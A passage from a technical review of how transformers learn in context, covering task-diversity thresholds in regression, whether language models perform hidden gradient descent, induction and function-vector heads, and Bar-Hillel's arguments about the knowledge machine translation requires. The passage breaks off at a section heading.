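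The evidence supports a weaker claim about standard transformers with softmax attention. They learn a general procedure that fits new weight vectors accurately within the range of their training, and its error falls across the middle layers about as fast as a second-order method's. Falling error alone is weak evidence of optimization because, as Fu and colleagues note, the predictions of language models also improve from layer to layer. The transformers' large errors on rescaled problems show that they don't implement any textbook method exactly. They could still be using a rough version of one that works only at familiar scales, or a mixture of approximations that has no name in statistics.

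These experiments do not settle whether standard transformers improve a candidate solution while they run or evaluate something closer to a fixed formula. That distinction matters much more to the question of learned optimizers than whether the procedure is closer to gradient descent or to Newton's method, which matters little because both methods improve a candidate solution.

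## How many different problems training must contain before a general method appears

Each of the 32 million prompts used to train Garg's network had a new weight vector, so remembering earlier vectors would have helped little. Most real data are more repetitive, and a network may do well by remembering what worked before. Raventós and colleagues therefore separated the number of prompts from the number of different weight vectors, which rise together in Garg's experiment. They found that a network can train on more than a hundred million prompts and still learn only the weight vectors in its training data, if there are few enough of them.

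### Remembering old rules and fitting new ones

In the main experiments, each weight vector has 8 numbers, each prompt has up to 16 examples, and the outputs contain random noise with variance 0.25. The rule for each prompt is a weight vector from a fixed pool of M. Two methods suit this kind of data, and both have exact formulas.

One method stores the whole pool and checks how well each stored vector explains the examples in the prompt. Its estimate is a weighted average of the stored vectors:

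ŵ = Σ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² )

Here w⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th vector in the pool and σ² is the variance of the noise. A stored vector that fits the examples badly gets a weight near zero. No other method has a lower average error on prompts whose rules come from the pool. "Pool method" is a shorter name for what Raventós and colleagues call the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator.

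The other method is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance. It does not use the pool. It is the best method when the weight vector can be anything from the bell-shaped distribution that the researchers drew their pools from.

Suppose the pool contains only the rules y = x and y = 4x, and the query is x = 3.

| Examples in the prompt | Rule | Pool method | Ridge regression | Correct answer |
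|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (2, 2) | y = x, in the pool | 3.00 | 2.86 | 3 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | y = 2x, not in the pool | 3.00 | 5.71 | 6 |

The pool method is more accurate on the stored rule because the penalty makes ridge regression's predictions a little low. On the new rule, the pool method chooses y = x, the nearer of its two options, and more examples of the new rule would only strengthen that choice.

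Since the pool method has the lowest possible training error, gradient descent should favour it for every M. In this set-up, a network that handles new rules well has not minimized its training error.

### A threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 weight vectors

The base network has 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts, or 128 million prompts. With a pool of 64 vectors, there were 2 million prompts for each vector, all with new inputs and new noise. The network still behaved like the pool method, close to perfect on the 64 rules and poor on new ones.

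With more than about 64 vectors, the network began to outperform the pool method on new rules, and it approached ridge regression gradually as the pool grew. Raventós and colleagues located their "task diversity threshold" by keeping the pool fixed and training on more prompts. The additional prompts moved the network's answers towards the pool method when the pool was small and towards ridge regression when it was large. The threshold is the pool size at which this direction changed, somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors, and performance did not suddenly jump there.

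| Weight vectors in the pool | Prompts per vector | Effect of more training on the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (2⁶) | 2,000,000 | Closer to the pool method |
| 1,024 (2¹⁰) | 125,000 | Closer to the pool method |
| 16,384 (2¹⁴) | 7,800 | Further from ridge regression |
| 32,768 (2¹⁵) | 3,900 | Closer to ridge regression |

The network with the larger pool still moved towards ridge regression when it saw each vector more often, which suggests that the shift was not caused by seeing each vector too rarely to remember it. The researchers quadrupled the number of prompts, so each of the 32,768 vectors came up about 15,600 times, twice as often as each of the 16,384 vectors had in the original run. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the number of prompts per step gave the same threshold.

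Two further tests support the idea that networks above the threshold use a general method. In one, the researchers tested the networks on rules halfway between pairs of pool vectors, adjusted to have a typical length. With 32 vectors in the pool, the network did no better on these than the pool method. With 1,024 it did better but fell short of ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. In the other, they averaged the weights of small networks trained on a fixed pool with those of networks trained on an unlimited supply of vectors. The averaged networks worked almost as well as the originals if the pool had more than about 8,000 vectors, but much worse if it had fewer. Above that size, training on a finite pool apparently leads to the same kind of solution as training on an unlimited one.

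### Why the larger networks do not just store the pool

It is doubtful that this happens because the pool becomes too big for the network. Halfway between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, the pool holds about 23,000 vectors, or 185,000 numbers. A transformer of the base network's shape has roughly 1.6 million weights in its layers, more than eight times as many.

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network stores the pool imprecisely. They replaced each stored vector in the pool method with a small cloud of possible vectors, and chose the cloud size that gave the best results on new rules. With 2¹³ or more vectors in the pool, the network still did better than this modified method.

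Up to a point, a larger network needs more varied training before it switches to a general method. A smaller network, with 4 layers of half the width, had its threshold near 2¹¹·⁵, or about 2,900 vectors. Its threshold and its number of weights are both an eighth of the base network's. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the base network wider had no effect, so the threshold does not keep rising in proportion to the number of weights.

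Weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero during training, reduces the number of different problems needed for a general method to appear, but it also makes that method less accurate. Both effects fit the idea that training tends towards solutions that need fewer or smaller weights, and that even without explicit weight decay, it can settle on such a solution when another has slightly lower training error.

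The threshold rose slowly, roughly in proportion to the dimension of the problem. It was roughly 2¹⁴ weight vectors in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, or about 2,000 vectors per dimension. The pool method would need far more, because it works well on a new rule only if a stored vector is close to that rule, and the number of vectors needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the dimension. At about a million vectors, the researchers' networks were close to ridge regression in every dimension they tried, while the pool method fell further behind as the dimension rose.

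### General methods that fade with longer training

A network trained on a pool below the threshold may still come close to a general method before it learns the pool. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for up to 2 million steps of 512 prompts each, or about a billion prompts. With small pools, the networks first moved towards ridge regression, then away from it as they learned the pool. For pools of up to 1,024 vectors, quadrupling the pool roughly doubled the time until this turning point. With larger pools, the networks kept approaching ridge regression until training ended.

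When training stops can therefore matter as much as what the data contain. A developer who trains a network on a few hundred rules and stops early might get one that also fits rules that were not in the data. Longer training on the same rules could remove that ability, even though it would improve the network's score on the task it was trained for.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading as a trade between fit and complexity. They treat the network's answers as a mixture of the pool method and the general method. The share of the pool method is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

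η = γ N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_pool^β − K_general^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the pool method's error is on the training data. K_pool and K_general are the lengths of the shortest programs for the two methods, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the networks' behaviour. When η is zero, each method has a share of one half. Early in training N is small, so the difference in program length matters most and the general method, whose program is shorter, has the larger share. As N grows, the pool method's better fit counts for more and can eventually outweigh its longer program.

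This is close to comparing storage of all a task's solutions with storage of a procedure that computes them. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each method's program length by compressing its code and data with ordinary software. Each added vector increases the size of the pool method's data but not of the code for ridge regression.

Setting η to zero gives the time at which the pool method takes over:

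N* = [ ln 2 · (K_pool^β − K_general^β) / (γ ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would make the general method last four times as long. If the larger pool also halved the pool method's advantage in fit, it would last sixteen times as long. Once the pool is so large that both methods give nearly the same answers, ΔL approaches zero and the general method may never fade.

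With only three fitted constants, the formula closely predicts the answers of networks trained on regression, classification and a problem about drawing balls from urns. In regression, it accounts for 97 percent of the variation on average. Wider networks had a smaller β, meaning a weaker bias toward short programs, and so memorized more. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues, who found higher thresholds when they enlarged their small network. A good fit to a network's answers does not prove that the network contains two separate methods, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a compressed program only roughly indicates what a transformer needs to run it.

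The two groups disagree about very long training. Raventós and colleagues expect a network above the threshold to keep moving towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that even with a large pool, the network drifts slowly towards the pool method. Their main example is a task in which the network estimates the proportions of different balls in an urn from a series of draws. If they are right, the threshold depends partly on how long the network trains. As evidence for a fixed threshold, Raventós and colleagues report that the small network's threshold did not move when they gave it eight times as much data. But an eightfold increase is a weak test of a drift that may take hundreds of times as long, so the question remains open for regression.

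### Number and spread

All the pools in these experiments came from the full range of possible weight vectors. Goddard and colleagues restricted that range. They first gave each network an unlimited supply of vectors from one cap of the sphere, so only the size of the cap varied. The networks had 10 layers and trained on about 7.4 million prompts, each containing 50 examples with ten-number inputs.

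When the cap extended less than about 120° from its pole, the networks fitted new rules inside the cap but did worse outside it. With caps of 120° or more, they did about equally well everywhere, including on vectors pointing directly away from the pole. Noise with variance 0.25 raised this threshold to about 135°.

In ten dimensions, most of the sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94 percent of the possible rules, not the two thirds one might expect from the angle. A 135° cap covers more than 99 percent. The networks that generalized to the whole sphere had thus trained on nearly all of it. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers only 75 percent of the surface. Goddard and colleagues found the transition near 120° there too, so the share of the surface covered cannot determine where the transition occurs.

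Even a small missing region makes a useful test, because the best method for the training data would fail there. It would never choose a vector that could not appear in training. Goddard and colleagues reckon that at best it would pick the nearest vector in the cap. For a 120° cap and a test vector near the opposite pole, the nearest one is 55° to 60° away, which gives an error of 0.85 to 1 on a scale where always answering zero gives 1. The networks' errors were far lower. As in the experiments with pools, the networks' ability to fit unfamiliar rules depended on their departing from the best possible method for the training data.

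When a prompt contained only a few examples, networks trained on smaller caps predicted better than least squares because they had learned roughly where the weight vector would point. A network trained on a 15° cap did worse than least squares once the prompt contained many examples. Some generality appeared with caps well below 120°. Networks trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1 percent of the sphere, did better on distant rules than choosing the nearest vector in the cap would, and they handled weight vectors shorter than any in training.

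Goddard and colleagues then limited the number of vectors as well as their spread. Their 480 networks fell into three regimes:

- With too few vectors, a network handles only the rules in its pool.
- With many vectors from a small cap, it also fits new rules from that cap but fails elsewhere.
- With many vectors from a large cap, it fits rules from anywhere on the sphere.

Spreading a small pool of vectors over a larger cap can make a network worse even inside the cap, probably because the vectors are then too far apart. Other changes also affect the required number of vectors and the required spread differently. Raventós and colleagues found that the required number rose with the dimension and, for small networks, with depth. Goddard and colleagues found that the required angle stayed near 120° in every dimension they tried and for networks of two, three and ten layers. But the angle depends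 on the kind of problem. It was about 135° for a yes-or-no version of regression, and about 60° or 135° for rules given by a tiny neural network, depending on how the researchers drew that network's weights.

### How few problems a single layer needs

Theory gives a much lower threshold for one layer of linear attention. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), Lu, Letey and colleagues calculated the layer's average error exactly for very large problems. The layer changes from memorizing to general in-context learning when the ratio of weight vectors to dimensions passes 1. For 8-dimensional weight vectors, this would mean about 8 vectors, compared with more than 16,000 for the base network of Raventós and colleagues.

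Wu, Zou and colleagues proved a similar result in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023). They showed that training such a layer on a small number of independent weight vectors is enough for it to nearly match the accuracy of well-tuned ridge regression on new vectors, if prompts are the same length as in training.

The difference arises because the pool method needs a separate comparison for every stored vector, which a single linear attention layer cannot make. The layer can only set a step size for each direction of the input. Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and training uses two rules, y = x₁ and y = x₂. If the prompts are long enough, the best layer takes a full step in both directions, so it also fits y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ or any other rule of this form. Training on two weight vectors, a single bit of variety, is therefore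 enough to produce a method for an unlimited number of rules. If training uses only y = x₁, the layer never learns to take a step in the second direction, and its predictions ignore x₂.

Kwon and colleagues proved a general version of this in June 2026. They drew the training vectors from several groups, each confined to its own few directions. With long prompts, the best linear attention layer fits every rule that combines those directions, even combinations that never occur in training. For rules outside those directions, its error is proportional to sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the new directions and the training directions. The layer fails to predict a quarter of the predictable variation at 30° and all of it at 90°.

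A six-layer transformer with ordinary attention behaved the same way. It was trained on two groups of five directions each, out of twenty. With long prompts, its error fell almost to zero on combinations of the two groups, but not on rules outside those combinations. In another experiment, each training prompt followed a multiple of one of three cosine curves, and the transformer also learned to fit mixtures of the three.

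The directions covered by the training vectors cannot explain the 120° transition, though. Even a 15° cap contains vectors that together cover all ten dimensions, so by this reasoning a network trained on it should be able to fit any rule. A likely reason it cannot is that a vector and its opposite are equally common in Kwon's groups but not in a cap. A layer that takes one gradient step from zero makes equally large errors on w and −w, so training it on half of the sphere works as well as training it on the whole. A deeper transformer can learn that the weight vector probably points towards the pole, which is useful in training but harmful elsewhere. Covering every direction therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for ordinary transformers to learn a general method.

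Training on more weight vectors can raise the error of even a single layer. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, September 2025) extended the solvable model to test rules drawn from a different distribution than the training rules. The error falls as the number of training vectors rises if the two distributions match well, but if they match badly, it can fall and then rise, or rise from the start. Additional vectors fit the layer more exactly to the directions that matter in training, which can increase its error when the test depends on other directions. Letey and colleagues also found that training on the same distribution as the test is not always best. Their measure of how well the two distributions match also predicted the performance of ordinary transformers trained on regression.

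Variety can also change how soon a general method appears. For one linear attention layer, Kwon and colleagues calculated that training on two groups that share some directions shortens the slow first phase by up to 17 percent, compared with training on all the directions at once. The layer learns the shared directions first, then quickly learns the rest.

### Consequences for measuring narrowness

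The base networks of Raventós and colleagues all did equally narrow work by the measures of input domain and output format, since their inputs came from the same distribution and their output was always one number. Yet the network trained on a pool of 64 rules could do little beyond those rules, while the one trained on 32,768 could also fit rules that were not in its pool. The networks differed only in the variety of solutions required, which rose from 6 bits to 15 bits, so these experiments favour variety of solutions as a measure over input domain and output format.

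A count in bits still doesn't work as a general measure. The general method took over at about 14.5 bits in one transformer, at 11.5 bits in a smaller one, and after a single bit in the example with one layer and two rules. The count also doesn't measure spread, which made a large difference to the networks of Goddard and colleagues.

Comparing the length of the stored solutions with the length of a procedure gives a better account, because it includes the size of the network and the length of training as well as the data. This account needs one correction, because the networks in the experiments stopped using the pool method long before they ran out of room. The deciding factor therefore seems to be how strongly training favors short solutions, rather than whether the long one fits.

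For a developer who wants to prevent general methods, the number of different rules in the data therefore matters more than the number of examples. The regression results don't establish a safe limit, because in regression every rule has the same form and is equally common. In real data, some patterns occur millions of times and others once, so a network might store the common ones and use a more general method for the rest. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and measure its diversity.

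The regression problems also have a short general solution that statisticians already knew. Where no such solution exists, as in labelling random noise, more variety might only lead to a longer list of special cases. Wurgaft and colleagues mention a related limit of their work, that two methods are enough to explain nearly everything their networks do. They expect their account to extend to settings with more candidate methods, such as a sequence problem for which some of them had identified four in an earlier paper.

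The threshold separates two methods that both adapt to the prompt. The pool method uses the examples to work out which rule applies, but it can choose only among stored rules. Raventós and colleagues compared answers, not internal calculations, so a network that passes their threshold has gained a general method but may or may not have become a learned optimizer.

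## Whether the regression results hold for language models

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, although engineers train them on ordinary text, not on prompts of this kind. Nobody seriously disputes that training on text produces in-context learning, but it is much less certain that the models do it by gradient descent, as the simplest regression networks of von Oswald and colleagues do.

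In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the regression papers rely on weights that researchers built by hand or trained only on lists of examples. Training on text may lead to quite different weights.

"Gradient descent" can also mean two things here. A prompt might affect the language model as if it had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the examples so that its own weights changed. Or the model might fit a small rule, like the weight vector of a regression problem, in its temporary values. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) warn in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that using one name for both can cause confusion.

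### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that prompting is a hidden form of fine-tuning. They start with a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀. Training adds a matrix ΔW, to which each example contributes its input xᵢ multiplied by an error signal eᵢ. The layer's output becomes

(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σ eᵢ (xᵢ·x)

The sum on the right has the form of linear attention, with xᵢ as the keys and eᵢ as the values. Dai and colleagues therefore treat attention to the examples in a prompt as an update to the layer's weights.

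The algebra is correct once softmax is left out, but it proves little because it holds for any values, including those in a layer with random weights. In gradient descent, eᵢ depends on how wrong the layer's output was. In a language model, the value is a transformed copy of what the network has computed at that position, and the equation doesn't require it to be an error.

The case therefore rests on their experiments with two GPT models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. For each of six sets of classification questions, they chose up to 32 examples. They either put these in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them in one pass, in the same order, changing only the weights that compute keys and values. The table gives the smaller model's results in percent. The last column covers the questions that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right after it, and gives the share that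 it also got right with the examples in the prompt.

| Data set | No examples | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| MR (sentiment) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Subj (sentiment) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| SST5 (sentiment, five grades) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
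| CB (does one statement follow from another?) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.5 |

The overlap is limited evidence that prompting and fine-tuning work in related ways. On SST2 the prompted model answered 92.7 percent of all questions correctly, so it would probably have made most of the same corrections even if the two methods were unrelated. The overlap on SST5 and CB is stronger evidence, but the questions that fine-tuning can fix may simply be easier, and CB has only 56 questions in total.

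Dai and colleagues also compared how prompting and fine-tuning change the output of the attention layers. The average similarity between the two changes was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, compared with about 0 for random changes, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They also built a form of attention that imitates momentum, a common addition to gradient descent. This modified attention raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. The gain is weak evidence that attention is a kind of gradient descent, because the modification also gives recent words more influence, which was already known to help language models.

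### Untrained networks and the order of examples

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-weight model and added untrained networks. An untrained network can't learn from its prompt, so it should score lower if the measure detects hidden fine-tuning. On five of the data sets, the similarity of attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both trained and untrained networks. A measure based on where the attention goes was higher for the trained model on average (0.22 versus 0.15), but not on every data set.

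They also found a flaw in the original measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs to the same length before subtracting one from another. If two unrelated random changes are large enough, this step alone can produce a similarity of 0.25 between them, which is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

A more basic reason to doubt the comparison is that fine-tuning uses the error at the final output to adjust every layer, including the first, whereas a prompt can affect a layer only through the layers before it. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent with the same limit, in which every layer has its own prediction and error. The similarity rose to 0.167, which is still low.

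Shen and colleagues compared predictions instead of internal values, using LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. Changing the order of eight examples changed the prompted model's predictions much more than the fine-tuned model's. Ordinary gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Deutch and colleagues reply that order does matter when training uses one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. But Shen and colleagues had also tested two common variants of gradient descent that can depend on order, and prompting was still more sensitive to order.

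Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Fine-tuned on 8 examples, LLaMA labelled 42 percent of the news topics correctly, and it needed 512 to reach 69 percent, roughly what prompting achieved with a handful. Shen and colleagues suspect that a prompted model recognizes the task from the examples and then uses what it already knows about it. An experiment from 2022, cited in *Learning without training* (2025), supports this. Replacing the labels in the examples with random ones did not reduce accuracy dramatically, though it should have if the model were fitting a rule to those labels.

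These results make hidden fine-tuning unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a language model fits a small rule in its temporary values. Shen and colleagues tried to test this by fine-tuning only one layer's value weights, and the results did not match prompting either. But a rule that exists only in temporary values need not correspond to any of the model's own weights. They also objected that von Oswald's construction would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99 percent zeros, while LLaMA's have far fewer. This objection is weak, because the same calculation written in rotated coordinates would contain hardly any zeros.

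More recent claims are narrower. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. They prove that attention can combine these answers in much the same way as policy gradient, a training method that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In their experiments, several language models attended more to high-scoring answers and shifted their outputs towards them, but a model that only imitated the best examples would do the same. *Context Collapse* (2026), a January overview, still bases its account of gradient descent on transformers trained for regression.

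### Heads that copy earlier patterns

Other researchers looked for the parts of language models that use the prompt. An attention layer has several parallel units, called heads, and some of them copy earlier words. If the word A is followed by B in a text and A later appears again, a copying head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next word. It finds B using a head in an earlier layer, which stores with each word a record of the preceding one.

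*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) stresses that this rule works for any A and B, so the heads do not store a table of word pairs. A copying head can therefore handle an unlimited number of patterns with one fixed procedure, without being a learned optimizer. A model could still search in other parts of its work, such as planning later words.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Copying heads formed early, at the same time as the models became much better at using context. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of the ability to use context. The evidence for large models was only correlational, and the researchers hypothesized that copying explains most in-context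 learning.

Later experiments confirm that copying heads matter for predicting repeated patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all copying heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their performance on artificial sequences to chance level, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm. Other parts of the model matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in eight small models, disabling the small network that follows attention in the same layer did about as much damage as disabling the strongest copying head, or more.

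### Vectors that stand for a job

Copying alone cannot explain how a model gives the opposite of a word that is not in the prompt's examples. Two papers from 2023 found that the model condenses the examples into a single internal vector that represents the task. One of them, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model examples of one task and inserted a vector taken from prompts for another. The model normally got 92 percent right when the examples asked for the next letter of the alphabet. With the vector for capitalizing letters inserted, it capitalized correctly in 77 percent of cases, even though the examples still asked for the next letter.

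*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traces such vectors to a small set of heads. The researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's average output from intact prompts, and checked whether the correct answer became more likely. The sum of the most effective heads' outputs is a "function vector". According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), a large model performs the task when this vector is added to an unrelated prompt.

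In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared copying heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They removed heads by replacing each one's output with its average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, removing copying heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did, as long as the main function-vector heads were kept.

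This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues because they used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token (a word or part of a word) of a text than the 50th. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found copying heads more important in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) reports a similar division in three models with different arrangements of layers. Function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples, while the effect of removing copying heads grew with the length of the preceding text. The two mechanisms may be related, since many function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's models began as copying heads and changed during training.

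One vector cannot always replace the examples in a prompt. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), inserting a vector worked as well as giving real examples on a task that drew on the model's knowledge, but hardly better than guessing on a task of sorting items into two categories. The paper suggests that information about the sorting rule is spread over several positions in the prompt.

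These experiments show that a model uses the vector, but not how it computes it. The examples might only help the model recognize a job it has stored, much as the pool method picks out a stored weight vector. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found something similar in small networks trained on sequences from up to 128 sources, each with its own probabilities. The output of one attention layer formed a separate cluster for each source. Or the model might compute a new vector from the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples. A regression weight vector has the same form after one gradient step from zero, so task vectors and gradient descent may be compatible explanations.

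### Bursts, rare items and variation within a class

If language models were not trained to learn from prompts, something in ordinary text must encourage it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested several properties of natural data, using images instead of text so that they could control each one. Each transformer was given eight handwritten characters with number labels and had to label a ninth. Each character normally had the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorize the labels or read them from the prompt. The researchers checked which it did by testing it on unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels.

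Networks learned from the prompt only if the data both came in bursts, with the character in question appearing three times among the eight examples, and included many different characters. This in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, while memorization declined. Giving each character several possible labels, with one used consistently within a prompt, also helped. Text has similar properties, since a rare name may appear several times on one page and then not again for thousands of pages.

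More surprisingly, networks relied more on the prompt when the drawings of each character varied more, which adds variety to the inputs without adding labels to learn. In the regression experiments, the number of different rules mattered more than the number of different inputs, but input variety can evidently matter too if it makes memorizing harder. A narrow input domain may therefore discourage in-context learning more than the regression results suggest.

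In most of these experiments, networks either memorized or learned from the prompt. They did both when a character's frequency was proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank from most to least common. Under this distribution, the ten most common of 12,800 characters make up about 29 percent of the data, and most of the others are very rare. Networks memorized the common characters and used the prompt for unfamiliar ones. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly the same pattern, which may help explain why language models have both abilities. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses rare items and bursts in its own sequences, and notes earlier findings that in-context learning takes much longer to appear without such properties, or never appears.

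None of this favours gradient descent in particular, since a network can solve Chan's test by finding the most similar character in the prompt and copying its label. As in the regression experiments, the network's design mattered as well as the data. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs never did better than guessing.

### Large models and toy networks as evidence

Experiments on language models can reveal mechanisms that researchers didn't design the training data to produce. They can also correct conclusions drawn from small networks. In the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt studied, copying heads and function-vector heads were about equally important for learning from examples. A large difference between them appeared only in bigger models.

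Researchers can prove things about toy networks that they cannot prove about a full language model. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. They proved that training moves its weights within a space of only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the formation of a copying head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the prompt's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

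Training on toy problems also lets researchers choose which rules a network sees and then test it on others. Raventós and colleagues used this control to distinguish networks that recognized stored rules from networks that fitted new ones. With a language model, researchers can seldom be sure that the training text did not include the task in the prompt or a similar one. The model could therefore succeed through recognition alone, and even a precise intervention on its attention heads would not rule this out.

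## What a translator has to know

Translation, like regression, has a fixed output format but requires an enormous variety of solutions. People who build translation systems have argued since the 1950s about what it takes to find the right reading of a sentence.

### The box in the pen

In the 1950s many researchers hoped that computers would soon translate as well as people, without human help. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University, surveyed their work and concluded that this was unachievable. He based his argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) on a very simple passage in which Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and other languages almost certainly have separate words for the two. English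 readers understand that the box is in a playpen without noticing the ambiguity, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could do the same.

Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, which isn't in a dictionary. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, thought a machine could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands those words. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will choose the writing pen in both "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", but the second sentence is about a playpen.

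Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought absurd, and that even an encyclopedia would leave things out. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious plan for making a machine do so.

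Bar-Hillel (1962) later wrote that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. Oettinger (1963) broadly agreed with his critique. The prediction has held up badly, because training on vast amounts of text gives a network something like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel ruled out, without anyone having to write it. His account of what the choice depends on has held up much better.

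### Kinds of knowledge

A translator may need to know about more than size. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) lists what it takes to translate a novel well, including knowledge of the author's life and of the society in which the story takes place. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) covers much more, with 3,456 texts, pictures and recordings that most current systems fail to translate correctly. The table's examples of gender, culture, specialist language and tone come from this collection.

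| Kind of knowledge | Source | What decides the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | "The box was in the pen" | A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen |
| Pronouns | "The vase didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", into German | The vase is too big, so "it" becomes *sie*. If the last word were "small", "it" would be the suitcase, *er* |
| Gender | "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", into Czech | Men hold men's records, so the usual feminine word for nurses is wrong |
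| Missing subjects | Japanese *Kinō kaimashita*, literally "yesterday bought" | "I bought it yesterday" if someone has just admired the speaker's coat, but "She bought it yesterday" if the question was about a sister's car |
| Names and culture | A Greek phrase, literally "Go cry, Charalambos", after a power cut and a missed deadline | The phrase means that everything has gone wrong, and nobody called Charalambos is involved |
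| Technical fields | "Submit your paper" to a research workshop, into German | Researchers submit an *Artikel* or a *Paper*, while *Papier* is what one writes on |
| Tone and intent | A sarcastic German remark, literally "you managed that really well" | Plain praise in English would reverse the meaning |

The pen and vase examples require general facts and a small inference. The Greek phrase requires a fact that no rule could supply, because its meaning can't be worked out from crying or Charalambos. A network has to store such phrases one by one, much as it has to store the labels of random noise. The Japanese sentence requires knowing who was talking about what, which is in the preceding conversation rather than in the network's weights.

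In 1960, Bar-Hillel pointed out another problem with translating specialist language. A chemistry dictionary almost always gives the right English word for a Russian one. But when the Russian word has a different meaning in an unusual sentence, the translation is wrong but still makes sense, so an editor is unlikely to notice the error.

### Testing for one piece of knowledge

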